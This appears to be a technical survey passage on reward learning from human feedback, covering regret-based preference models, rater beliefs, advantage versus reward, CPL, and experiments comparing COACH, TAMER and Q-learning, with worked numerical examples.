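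When a robot learns from praise, an error in the expectation it assumes causes an equal error in its estimate of a behaviour's worth. Suppose a behaviour is worth 3 and the person expected 0, so they praise it 82% of the time. A robot that assumes they expected 5 will estimate the behaviour's worth as 8. A small mistake therefore does only a little harm, and if the robot makes the same mistake about every behaviour, it still ranks them correctly.

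The ranking can be wrong when expectations differ. Suppose the same person expects 5 from an established robot. It does something worth 6, and they praise it only 62% of the time. A designer who assumes an expectation of 5 for both robots will estimate the established robot's behaviour at 6 and the newcomer's at 8, although the newcomer's is worth 3.

The robot's model was far off about the rug. With w = 3, the true probability of praise was 95%, but the model put it at 27%. A guarantee that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model helps little when the model's error is that large. *Human irrationality* (2021) likewise found, in simulations, that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a route because they can't see a better reward further away,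 and a robot that assumes they can see it misjudges what they value.

### Beliefs about what a system will do, and what it did

A rater may also have expectations about what happens after a clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge actions by their advantage under the policy they imagine the agent will follow, whereas the regret model uses the optimal policy. People might base the imagined policy on the agent's current behaviour, on similar agents they have seen, or on the best they think such an agent could do.

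Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 1, falling off is worth −1, and the safe road is worth 0. A rater who thinks the car will arrive nine times in ten values the cliff road at 0.8 and prefers it. If the trained car arrives only three times in ten, the cliff road is worth −0.4, and following the rater's preference makes the car worse.

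Dandekar and colleagues primed participants to change their beliefs about an agent's abilities, and this significantly changed the participants' preferences. The study is more direct evidence that beliefs matter than the dog-training experiment, though participants chose between behaviours rather than giving praise. In the simulations, raters who assumed that the agent would behave optimally often produced worse policies than raters with more realistic beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should ideally judge by what the agent will be capable of after training, which raters may find hard to predict.

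People can also be wrong about what a system has just done. In one well-known case, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to correct for this by modelling what the rater believes happened. They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball:

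feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature × worth of feature)

actual worth = Σ (actual strength of feature × worth of feature)

A designer who knows the rater's beliefs can use the first equation to find what each feature is worth, then use the second to score what really happened. Suppose a rater gives a clip 10 because they believe the hand grasped the ball gently. The designer infers that grasping and gentleness together are worth 10, but knows that the hand missed, and so scores the clip 0.

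This doesn't show how the 10 points divide between grasping and gentleness, so the designer can't yet score a rough grasp. If the rater gives 4 to another clip in which they believe the hand grasped the ball roughly, grasping is worth 4 and gentleness 6. Lang and Forré call a model of the rater's beliefs *complete* when no such ambiguity remains for any possible behaviour. The designer can guarantee this by showing clips that produce varied enough beliefs.

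In practice, designers don't know exactly what raters believe, or even which features they have in mind. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model can be good enough if a linear formula can translate its features into the rater's in a way that fits the rater's beliefs. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large pre-trained AI models, but their paper is theoretical, so this remains to be tested.

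Their equations cover what the rater thinks happened, but not what the rater expected. Suppose the same rater had expected a rough grasp, worth 4, and reported only the difference. The gentle grasp would get 6 and the rough one 0. A designer who ignored the expectation would correctly conclude that gentleness is worth 6, but wrongly conclude that grasping is worth nothing. The rater would reveal the value of grasping only after seeing the hand miss the ball and scoring the miss −4.

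## When relative judgements can stand in for reward

A rater who reports only how behaviour compares with a baseline may still give a designer enough information to find the best policy. Whether it is enough depends on the baseline, which clips the rater compares, and how the learner uses the numbers it extracts.

### What unlimited choices reveal

Suppose a person compares every possible pair of clips of a given length, infinitely many times each. Knox and colleagues (2022) call a preference model *identifiable* if these choices always lead a learner to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the person's own. The two reward functions may still differ, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best.

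Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable. Optimal clips have a regret of 0 and all other clips have more, so the person ranks the optimal clips first. Any reward function that reproduces the person's choices must rank the same clips first. Those clips show which actions are optimal in each state, so the optimal policies must be the same too. The proof holds even if the person doesn't follow the logistic formula, as long as they choose the clip with less regret more than half the time and have no preference when the regrets are equal.

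The guarantee covers only the task in which the person made the choices. Suppose the robot in the earlier example, which is penalised an extra w for each step on a rug, can either cross in four steps, two of them on the rug, or go round in eight. Crossing is best whether w is 0.5 or 1.5, so a learner could infer the wrong value of w and still behave perfectly. If someone then moves the furniture and shortens the way round to six steps, the robot should cross at w = 0.5 but go round at w = 1.5. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this problem for several kinds of data, including comparisons. They work out which differences between reward functions can't be detected even with infinite data, and when those differences matter for what the designer wants to do next.

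### Where partial return leaves gaps

Knox and colleagues also proved that choices based on partial return sometimes contain too little information, and described three situations where this happens.

One case is when raters never make mistakes. In the earlier choice between a safe 0 and a gamble with an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10, the agent should gamble if the prize is 11 and play safe if it is 9. A rater who follows partial return ranks winning first, the safe choice second and losing last for both prizes, so the learner receives identical data from two tasks with opposite solutions. A rater who follows regret prefers both results of the gamble to the safe choice when the prize is 11, and prefers the safe choice to both when it is 9.

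People make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so occasional mistakes can reveal the size of the difference. Under the logistic formula, a rater would choose playing safe over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. These rates could distinguish the two prizes in principle, but no designer will collect that many comparisons. It would be easier to ask people, before they know the result, whether they would take the gamble. According to Knox and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues make a similar change in their analysis of partial return, letting people compare probability distributions over behaviour.

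The same gap can appear without any gambling. Suppose an agent can either end an episode at once with a penalty of 10 or take two steps with a smaller penalty each. An error-free rater who sees one step at a time will prefer a step with a penalty of 4 or 6 to one with a penalty of 10, even though two steps add up to 8 in the first case and 12 in the second. Knox and colleagues show how to build an example like this for clips of any fixed length.

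Another gap appears when episodes can vary in length, and here mistakes don't help. In the task where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, a learner that adds 2 to every reward makes each step earn 1 point instead. The agent then does better by avoiding the goal, because reaching it stops the points. From five steps away, heading straight for the goal earns 5 points, while wandering for 100 steps earns 100. As the delivery study showed, a partial return learner can't detect this change from clips of equal length, but a regret learner can.

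If every episode lasts the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward does no harm. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why designers often fix the episode length.

The last gap concerns single-step clips, which are common in language-model training. Suppose an agent can earn 2 and stop, or earn 1 now and 3 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second option is worth 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, so it is better. With a factor of 0.2, it is worth only 1.6, so the first option is better. A single-step clip contains only the immediate reward, so a rater who follows partial return prefers the 2 in either case, and we can't learn anything about the discount factor from those choices. A rater who follows regret takes the later reward into account, so their choices change with the factor.

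These proofs assume unlimited data, but Knox and colleagues found a similar difference with limited data. They created 100 random variants of the delivery task and had simulated raters follow one model or the other. Each learner assumed the same model as its raters. The regret learner reached near-optimal driving on more maps at every dataset size, whether or not the raters made errors. This shows what designers would gain if people followed regret exactly, but the human choices in the delivery study followed it only roughly.

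### Why a frozen baseline works

Identifiability concerns what a learner can infer from choices. A learner that receives a relative score for every step might instead use the scores directly as rewards. Whether this is safe depends on how the scores add up across steps.

Suppose a rater scores each step by its advantage over a fixed baseline policy b, while the learner follows another policy, π. If a step earns r and leads from state s to state s′, its advantage in a deterministic task is

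A_b = r + V_b(s′) − V_b(s)

When chance plays a part, the same equation holds on average. If we add up the advantages over an episode, the values of the states in the middle cancel, as they do when we add up regret. The value after the end is 0. What remains is the total reward minus V_b(start). Since the average total reward under π is V_π(start),

average sum of advantages = V_π(start) − V_b(start)

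This result is called the *performance difference lemma*. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the same proof with discounting, which shrinks each advantage by the same factor as the reward at that step.

The invented scores for the dog-training routes show what the lemma means in practice:

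| Route | Return | Total advantage over the bad dog | Total advantage over the good dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −13 | 0 | −8 |
| Alright | −7 | +6 | −2 |
| Good | −5 | +8 | 0 |

Each column of advantages differs from the returns by a constant. The totals therefore rank the routes correctly whether the rater's baseline is poor or excellent, as long as it stays the same.

Scores of this kind are a form of *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds a helper reward to make a task easier to learn. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a helper reward does not change which policy is best if it equals the change in some fixed function of the state. An advantage over a frozen baseline meets this condition, because it adds only the change in V_b to the original reward. It can also speed up learning, because a move that sets up a later success earns credit at once.

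The cancellation also prevents a loop from seeming more rewarding than it is. If an agent walks in a circle in a deterministic task without discounting, V_b cancels completely and the advantages sum to the real reward for the lap. Most participants in Ho's experiments gave a lap through the garden a positive total score. Unless they thought the lap itself was worth something, their scores can't have been advantages over any fixed baseline.

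The guarantee fails if the baseline changes. Suppose a rater compares the alright route with the bad dog and gives it +6 in total, then later compares the good route with the alright dog and gives it +2. A learner that pools these scores will prefer the alright route, although it is 2 points worse. If the baseline changes mid-episode, the values don't cancel even within that episode. If the old baseline policy would earn 2 from the current state and the new one would earn 6, the total will be 4 points too low.

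A designer can correct whole-episode totals if the episodes start in the same state and the rater has scored one route against both baselines. The alright route earns +6 against the bad dog and 0 against itself, so adding 6 to the later totals raises the good route from +2 to the correct +8. Scores for single steps are harder to correct because the correction depends on the states before and after each step.

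Even with a frozen baseline, the step with the highest advantage is not always the best one. Suppose an agent can go left and end the episode with 3 points, or go right for 0 points and then choose between 0 and 10. The baseline policy goes left, but would choose the 0 if it went right. Going left has an advantage of 0 and going right has an advantage of −3, so an agent that always takes the step with the highest advantage gets 3 points. An agent that plans ahead goes right, because going right and then taking the 10 has a total advantage of −3 + 10 = +7.

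The conflict disappears if the baseline is the optimal policy. Going right then has an advantage of 0 and going left has an advantage of −7, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. The rater's baseline therefore determines whether a learner should treat advantages as rewards or pick the action with the highest advantage.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Many designers treat advantages as rewards without knowing it. A learner that assumes partial return gives each step a number, adds up the numbers in each clip and compares the totals. If people choose by regret instead, the numbers that best fit their choices are estimates of the optimal advantage. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox and colleagues investigated what happens when the designer then trains an agent to maximize these estimates as if they were reward.

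The mistake is harmless when the advantages are exact. The best action in every state scores 0 and the rest score less, so an agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by acting optimally throughout. This holds for any discount factor, since discounting 0 leaves it at 0.

Estimates are riskier because adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change the predicted choices between clips of equal length. The learner therefore can't determine from the data that the best action in each state should score exactly 0.

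Suppose a robot can either finish its task, which has a true advantage of 0, or turn on the spot, which has a true advantage of −0.1 and leaves it where it was. The learner's estimates are both 0.15 too high, so it gives finishing +0.15 and turning +0.05. The true advantages of 100 turns add up to −10, but the estimates add up to +5, and the robot can still collect the 0.15 for finishing afterwards. If it maximises the total of these estimates, it will keep turning.

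Knox and colleagues recommend letting clips run past the end of an episode. The agent stays in its final state, called an *absorbing state*, and earns 0 for each extra step. Suppose the robot finishes on its first move in one clip and then does nothing for two steps, while in another it makes three good moves and is still working. Both clips have a regret of 0, so people should choose each equally often. If all the estimates for real moves are 0.15 too high, the first clip adds up to 0.15 and the second to 0.45, and the learner predicts that people will choose the second 57% of the time. That prediction doesn't match people's choices, so training on them now reduces the error.

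Another remedy is to subtract the highest estimate in each state from all the estimates there, so that the best action always scores 0. In 90 small grid worlds, this removed any difference between treating the estimates as rewards and picking the action with the highest estimate. Knox and colleagues still advise against it. The subtraction could change which policies are optimal if people's choices follow partial return, and a designer who is sure that the choices follow regret doesn't need to treat the estimates as rewards.

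They tested the first remedy on 30 random grid worlds, using simulated raters who compared three-move clips by regret. Including steps after the end had a large effect on performance when the learner treated its estimates as rewards, but no noticeable effect when it picked the action with the highest estimate. The extra steps moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

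To find out when the remaining errors matter, Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the estimates in 1,080 runs on grids of at most ten cells. They varied the number of choices, the length of the clips and whether the raters made errors. The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the highest estimated total for any loop predicted which method would do better. A positive total makes a reward-maximising agent repeat the loop forever, which helps if the task should continue and hurts if it should end. A negative total makes the agent end the episode, with the opposite results.

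This explains why the mistake so often does no visible damage, but it doesn't help a designer avoid it. The researchers could not say what determines whether the highest-scoring loop has a positive or negative score, and the designer of a larger system may be unable to check every loop.

### Picking the highest advantage

Knox and colleagues prefer to have the agent pick the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state. The robot in the example would then finish its task, because +0.15 is more than +0.05, and adding the same constant to both estimates would not change its choice. In their conference slides, they answer "No!" when asking whether designers should use the estimates as rewards, but add that doing so is less harmful than they had expected.

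Picking the action with the highest estimated advantage also saves work, because a reward-maximising agent has to run a reinforcement learning algorithm to discover what the estimates already show. In a test on 100 grid worlds, such an algorithm learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true rewards, as we would expect if advantages act as reward shaping. An agent that picked the action with the highest estimate from the start still did better.

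The evidence for this approach comes from simulated raters whose choices did follow regret. If people instead choose by partial return, the estimates are rewards, and picking the move with the highest one ignores later rewards. In the task where each step loses 1 point, for example, all moves would look equally good. Treating the estimates as rewards is safer because it can work under either model, provided that the clips include steps after the episode ends.

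The human data from the delivery study point to a different risk. Suppose people judged single moves with the average weights from that study, 0.94 for the ending value and −0.53 for the starting value. From the cell next to the destination, where the van's value is 50, completing the delivery would score 50 − 0.53 × 50 = 23.5. Moving one cell away would score −1 + 0.94 × 49 − 0.53 × 50 = 18.6, and moving back would score 20.0. An agent that picks the higher-scoring move would complete the delivery, but one that adds up scores across moves can earn 38.6 by driving away and back, and can repeat the trip for ever.

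If a rater subtracts only part of the starting value, the values don't cancel when the ratings are added up along an episode. The problem is worse under Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, which doesn't subtract the starting value at all. They suggest that bootstrapped return might also describe how people rate single clips. If so, a designer could use such ratings to choose between actions in the same state, but should not add them up along an episode. Picking the action with the highest score is safer in this respect, because every action available in a state shares the same starting value. It works even if the rater subtracts only part of that value, as long as the rater accurately predicts what follows each action.

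### Making regret affordable

Learning a reward function from regret-based choices is difficult in practice because the learner needs the optimal values under every candidate reward function it tries. The same problem arose in the delivery study.

Knox and colleagues estimated these values from their library of policies using *successor features*. They described each reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of moves or collisions. For each policy, they calculated once how much of each feature it would accumulate starting from every state. They could then find what the policy earns under a new reward function just by multiplying these totals by the new weights and adding the results. The value of the best policy in the library served as an estimate of the optimal value.

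In the rug example, suppose the library contains one policy that crosses the rug and another that goes round it. With w = 1, they earn −6 and −8, so the estimated optimal value is −6. With w = 3, they earn −10 and −8, so the estimate is −8. If the library contained only the first policy, the estimate at w = 3 would be −10, and a robot that crossed the rug would appear to have no regret when its true regret was 2. The method therefore needs a library with good policies for any reward function the learner might consider. It also needs features that capture what people care about.

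Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, consider this approach too brittle for anything beyond simple grid worlds. Their own method, known as CPL, learns a policy from the choices without learning a reward function first. It relies on a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In that setting, the optimal advantage of an action is directly related to how often the optimal policy chooses it:

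A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

Here π*(a|s) is the probability that the optimal policy takes action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. Hejna and colleagues replace the advantages in the regret model with these logarithms, which gives

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(α Σ₁ log π(a|s) − α Σ₂ log π(a|s))

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip, and later steps can count for less. They then adjust the policy π until it predicts people's choices as well as possible.

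Suppose α = 1, there is no discounting, and the current policy would take all the actions in clip 1 with a combined probability of 0.4 and all those in clip 2 with 0.1. The formula then gives a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 that a person will choose clip 1. If people choose clip 1 more often than that, training makes the actions in clip 1 more likely.

This also removes the error that made the robot turn on the spot. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, so the learner can't add a constant to every advantage. Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL finds the optimal policy if it learns from unlimited choices by people who follow the regret model. With less data, it still learns a policy that is optimal for some reward function, though not necessarily the right reward function.

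Another difficulty is that when data are limited, many policies can predict the same choices equally well, including some that favour actions that appear in none of the clips. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by giving the rejected clip less weight in the formula, so a policy scores better if it keeps to actions in the data.

They tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, with simulated raters whose choices followed regret. The main alternative learned a reward function on the assumption that choices followed partial return, then trained a policy to maximise it. It therefore treated advantages as rewards, as in the grid-world experiments. When each clip appeared in only one comparison and the learner received exact measurements of the scene, CPL did better on five of the six tasks. When the learner saw images instead, the two methods were about equal with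 few comparisons, and CPL did better on four tasks with many comparisons. CPL also trained about 1.6 times as fast and needed less than a quarter as many parameters.

Hejna and colleagues also used small sets of human choices about two simulated walking robots. The table gives the scores, where higher is better. The last column shows a rival method with a more elaborate, transformer-based reward model.

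| Robot and data | Human choices | CPL | Reward model, then policy | Transformer reward model, then policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert | 100 | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, replayed training | 500 | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 100 | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, replayed training | 500 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

CPL was clearly the best on one dataset and clearly the worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect it did badly there because a single person had made the choices by rules planned in advance, which may not have matched regret. The method's guarantee depends on how people choose. They also had to train a separate model to predict people's choices and generate extra comparisons from it, so the table doesn't show what CPL can learn from a few hundred choices alone. CPL assumes that the designer knows the rater's discount factor, even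 though regret-based choices could in theory reveal it.

### Later methods

Several later papers build on CPL. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) starts from it to learn safe policies from data collected in advance. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* acknowledges that maximising the learned advantages as rewards could produce an equivalent policy, but uses CPL to avoid the difficulties of reinforcement learning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* derives a similar method for training a language model's policy directly.

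*SP3O* also uses no reward model. Its preference model, which lies between partial return and regret, assumes that the rater understands what happens under the policy they are judging, but not that they know the optimal policy.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that CPL ignores which agent produced each clip. The optimal advantage of a move assumes that the agent will behave optimally afterwards, but the agent in the clip may act badly. Suppose the best possible result from some state is 10, and a poor driver makes the right first move but will probably go on to earn only 6. The move has an optimal advantage of 0. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* instead subtracts the best possible result from the driver's expected result, which gives the move −4. It calls this shortfall regret, although Knox and colleagues use that word for the negated optimal advantage.

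If people judge clips in this second way, a learner that assumes an optimal agent made every clip will draw the wrong conclusions, particularly from a dataset that mixes clips from good and bad policies. The paper's remedy is to label each clip with the policy that produced it. A designer who pools choices from different stages of training would therefore have to record which version of the learner people were watching.

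## Learning algorithms tested with absolute and relative feedback

When a trainer scores a robot as it moves, the learning algorithm has to turn each score into a change of behaviour, and the right change depends on what the score means. MacGlashan and colleagues compared an algorithm that treats feedback as reward, one that treats it as a label, and one of their own that treats it as an advantage.

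### Reward, label or advantage

*Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, treats feedback as reward to accumulate. It keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the total that will follow each action. When action a earns feedback f and leads from state s to s′, the estimate changes to

Q(s,a) + α [f + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is the highest estimate for any action in the next state. The maximum term means that praise can raise the estimate for an action taken several steps earlier.

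TAMER, Knox and Stone's method, treats feedback as a label to predict. Its estimate, H(s,a), changes to

H(s,a) + α [f − H(s,a)]

and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted score. The formula has no term for the next state because trainers, as *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains, already have an action's long-term effects in mind when they judge it. A later version, which *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls VI-TAMER, does add up the predicted feedback over future steps.

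COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, treats feedback as an advantage, meaning an estimate of how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues replaced the critic with a person.

In its simplest form, COACH stores a number for each action in each state, which we can call the action's strength. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to e raised to its strength. After the agent takes action a and receives feedback f:

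- The strength of a rises by α f (1 − π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a.
- The strength of every other action b falls by α f π(b|s).

If two actions are equally likely and α is 0.2, a score of +1 raises the probability of the scored action from 50% to 55%. A score of −1 lowers it to 45%, and a score of 0 leaves it unchanged.

### Why the baseline drops out

COACH builds on a result by Sutton and colleagues (1999) for improving a policy in small steps. On average, each step should follow Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s), where Q is the action value under the current policy and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change that raises the probability of action a. COACH uses the trainer's feedback in place of Q.

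Suppose the trainer reports Q(s,a) − b(s), where b(s) is any baseline that doesn't depend on the action. The average contribution of the baseline, leaving aside its minus sign, is

Σ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all actions. The first step uses the fact that π ∇log π equals ∇π. The second uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount.

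We can check this with the single decision from earlier, in which the actions earn 0, 6 and 10. Suppose the learner picks them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so its policy is worth 3.8. The last column gives the average change in each action's strength, before multiplying by α. This average is the same for all three kinds of feedback.

| Action | Probability | Feedback as value | Feedback as advantage | Feedback as shortfall from the best | Average change in strength |
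|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0 | −3.8 | −10 | −1.90 |
| a2 | 0.3 | 6 | +2.2 | −4 | +0.66 |
| a3 | 0.2 | 10 | +6.2 | 0 | +1.24 |

A designer who uses COACH on this task therefore doesn't need to know which of these baselines the rater has in mind. But the result holds only on average. A rater who reports shortfalls criticises a2 every time the agent tries it, and a2 gains strength only because a1 gets harsher criticism more often. This requires small steps and an agent that keeps trying all its actions. If every score were 100 points too high, the first action the agent tried would get a large boost, and the agent might never try the others.

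The baseline also has to be the same for every action. A diving judge who allows for difficulty scores a somersault against a lower standard than a plain dive. The two baselines don't cancel, so the learner will attempt somersaults more often than the results justify.

In longer tasks, the proof also requires feedback to be based on the action's value under the learner's current policy. Feedback that measures how far an action falls short of optimal behaviour is based on the optimal policy instead, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. It may still work, since the best action in each state gets the highest feedback. Even with the right feedback, COACH is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, where no small change to the policy improves it.

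### Acting faster than a trainer can react

People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond to what they see. MacGlashan and colleagues used a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it could make up to 24 more decisions before the trainer pressed a button. Their real-time version of COACH repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program adds up any feedback that arrived in the meantime. Pressing a button twice counts double.
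2. The program retrieves the action from d steps ago, which is probably what the trainer was reacting to. On the robot, d was 6, or about 0.2 seconds.
3. It multiplies a running record, the *eligibility trace*, by a factor λ between 0 and 1, then adds the change that would make the retrieved action more likely.
4. It changes the policy by α × feedback × trace.

The trace lets one score affect a series of actions. The robot had two traces. Scores of +1 and −1 used a λ of 0.95, so an action from a second earlier counted about a fifth as much as the latest one. A score of +4 used a λ of 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still counted about 70% as much. Since each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, a +4 rewarded almost everything the robot had done.

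Eligibility traces make COACH more sensitive to a shifted baseline, because each action also gets credit for the scores that follow it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that this extra credit does no harm if the scores are exact advantages, since later advantages average zero whatever the agent did before. But suppose every score is 18 points too low, as may have happened in the dog-training experiment. If the trace doesn't fade, an action that leads to ten more steps gets an extra −180, and the agent learns to end episodes early.

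### Three learners on a grid

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the algorithms on a larger version of the dog's grid, eight cells wide and five high. The agent started in one corner and earned 5 points for reaching the next corner along the same edge. It lost 1 point for entering any of the six cells between the corners, so the best route was to step away from the edge and go around them.

A program provided three kinds of feedback:

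- **Task feedback** was the task's own reward, which was 0 for most steps.
- **Action feedback** was +1 for a move that matched an optimal policy, −1 for entering a penalty cell and +5 for reaching the goal.
- **Improvement feedback** was the exact advantage over the learner's current policy.

The researchers ran each combination of learner and feedback 99 times, stopped any episode that reached 1,000 steps, and compared the median number of steps taken to reach the goal.

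| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Did best | Could fail to learn | Did poorly without a trace |
| Action | Did badly because it avoided the goal | Did best | Did almost as well as TAMER |
| Improvement | Mostly floundered, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Did very badly at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH did poorly with task feedback partly because it was run without a trace, so the reward at the goal couldn't affect earlier moves. When the researchers added a trace with a λ of 0.9, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning. COACH was therefore the only one of the three learners that coped with all three kinds of feedback.

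Some of the failures don't show up in the medians. TAMER's median was close to COACH's after about ten episodes of improvement feedback, even though more than a quarter of TAMER's runs timed out in every episode. The 29% and 14% aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of runs that never improved and the second is the share that still did badly at the end.

TAMER's 29% failure rate has a further problem. MacGlashan and colleagues print an update for TAMER that adds α f to the estimate each time, whereas TAMER normally moves the estimate towards f. With α at 0.2, fifty scores of +1 would bring the printed version's estimate to 10 and the normal version's close to 1. The printed version ranks actions by the total feedback they have received, so an action can rank higher just because the agent took it more often. If the formula is not a misprint, we can learn little about TAMER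 itself from the failure rate.

Shah and colleagues describe the original TAMER, which does move its estimate towards the feedback. In a small simulation, they found that it also had difficulty learning from advantages. This supports the general finding, but not the exact rate.

Unlike a person, the simulated trainer was also never late, tired or wrong about how the learner usually behaved.

### Training a robot in two minutes

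MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could move forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. The trainer used a games controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1, and couldn't see how the robot's software processed the camera images.

The robot learned five behaviours with COACH. Three were responses to a pink ball: following it, hiding from it, and approaching it from a distance but backing away when close. The other two combined simpler skills. In one, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, and to do the same with a cylinder. When the trainer then put out both objects, the robot went back and forth between them. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and gave a +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without being lured.

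TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the combined ones. It tended to forget its training on the ball while the trainer was teaching it about the cylinder, and it lacked the long trace needed to reward the whole trip behind the lure.

The trainer, one of the authors, knew how both algorithms worked and trained in ways that suit COACH, such as tapering praise, so the study doesn't show whether an ordinary user could do the same. It shows that COACH can train a fast-moving robot, but not how often it would succeed, because the paper describes the outcomes without counting attempts or measuring success rates.

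### When praise ends the praised behaviour

The researchers also set up a case in which a reward made TAMER stop doing the right thing. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it could see the ball, and to move forward if it could see only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, then taught it to move forward. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove forward after the trainer rewarded it once for staying.

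To see why, suppose TAMER predicts a score of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. The single press produces a label of 1. With a step size of 0.6, the new estimate for staying is

5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6

This is below 3, so the robot moves. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) explains that the estimate is high because TAMER adds the credit from several rewards into one label, so rapid presses produce a large label.

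COACH can't make this mistake, because any positive score makes the action more likely. If the strengths were 5 and 3, the robot would stay 88% of the time, and one score of +1 with the same step size would raise that to about 89.5%. The update printed for the grid simulation couldn't make the mistake either, since it would raise the estimate for staying from 5 to 5.6. So the robot study and the simulation seem to have tested different versions of TAMER.

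TAMER takes weaker praise as evidence that the behaviour has become worse, so trainers who taper their praise can harm its learning. The original algorithm, as Shah and colleagues print it, skips any step without feedback. Reducing praise gradually could therefore do damage that going straight from strong praise to silence would not.

### Episodic COACH

Shah and colleagues found a different weakness in COACH, which is that it ignores a task's discount factor. Suppose an agent can go left to earn 4 and then 10, or go right to earn 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, left is worth 4 + 5 = 9 and right is worth 10, so the agent should go right. If the trainer reports the reward for each step, COACH with a trace that doesn't fade compares the undiscounted totals, 14 and 10, and learns to go left.

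Their remedy, *episodic COACH* (E-COACH), multiplies feedback given t steps into an episode by γ^t. Its trace resets at the start of each episode and doesn't decay within it. They argue that E-COACH converges whether the trainer's feedback is the reward, the advantage, or 1 for correct actions and 0 for incorrect ones.

The abstract says the original COACH can be suboptimal with all three kinds of feedback. The body of the paper supports this for rewards and correct-or-incorrect labels, but says COACH should converge with advantages, for the reason MacGlashan and colleagues gave. So the criticism doesn't apply to advantages, the kind of feedback COACH was designed for. It also matters only if the designer really wants the agent to give less weight to later rewards.

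The proof for correct-or-incorrect labels also has a gap, because it assumes that an agent that always acts correctly collects a 1 at every step forever, but many tasks end at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in ten correct steps collects a discounted total of 9.6, while one that alternates forever between a correct step and a step back collects about 50. Q-learning had the same problem in the grid simulation.

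Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER on a ten-by-ten grid, with ten runs for each of three kinds of feedback. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three. This need not contradict the 14% failure rate that MacGlashan and colleagues reported for Q-learning with advantages, because at that rate all ten runs would succeed about 22% of the time.

### Feedback that goes stale

The original COACH uses each score only once. Neural networks usually need far more data than a trainer can supply, so designers store past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly. This is risky with relative feedback because each stored score compares an action with a policy that the learner no longer follows.

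Suppose a learner chooses between actions a1, a2 and a3, which give rewards of 0, 6 and 10. At first it picks a1 80% of the time and the others 10% each, so its expected reward is 1.6 and the relative feedback for a2 is +4.4. After more training, it picks a3 80% of the time and the others 10% each. Its expected reward is now 8.6, so the feedback for a2 should be −2.6, but the buffer still contains the +4.4.

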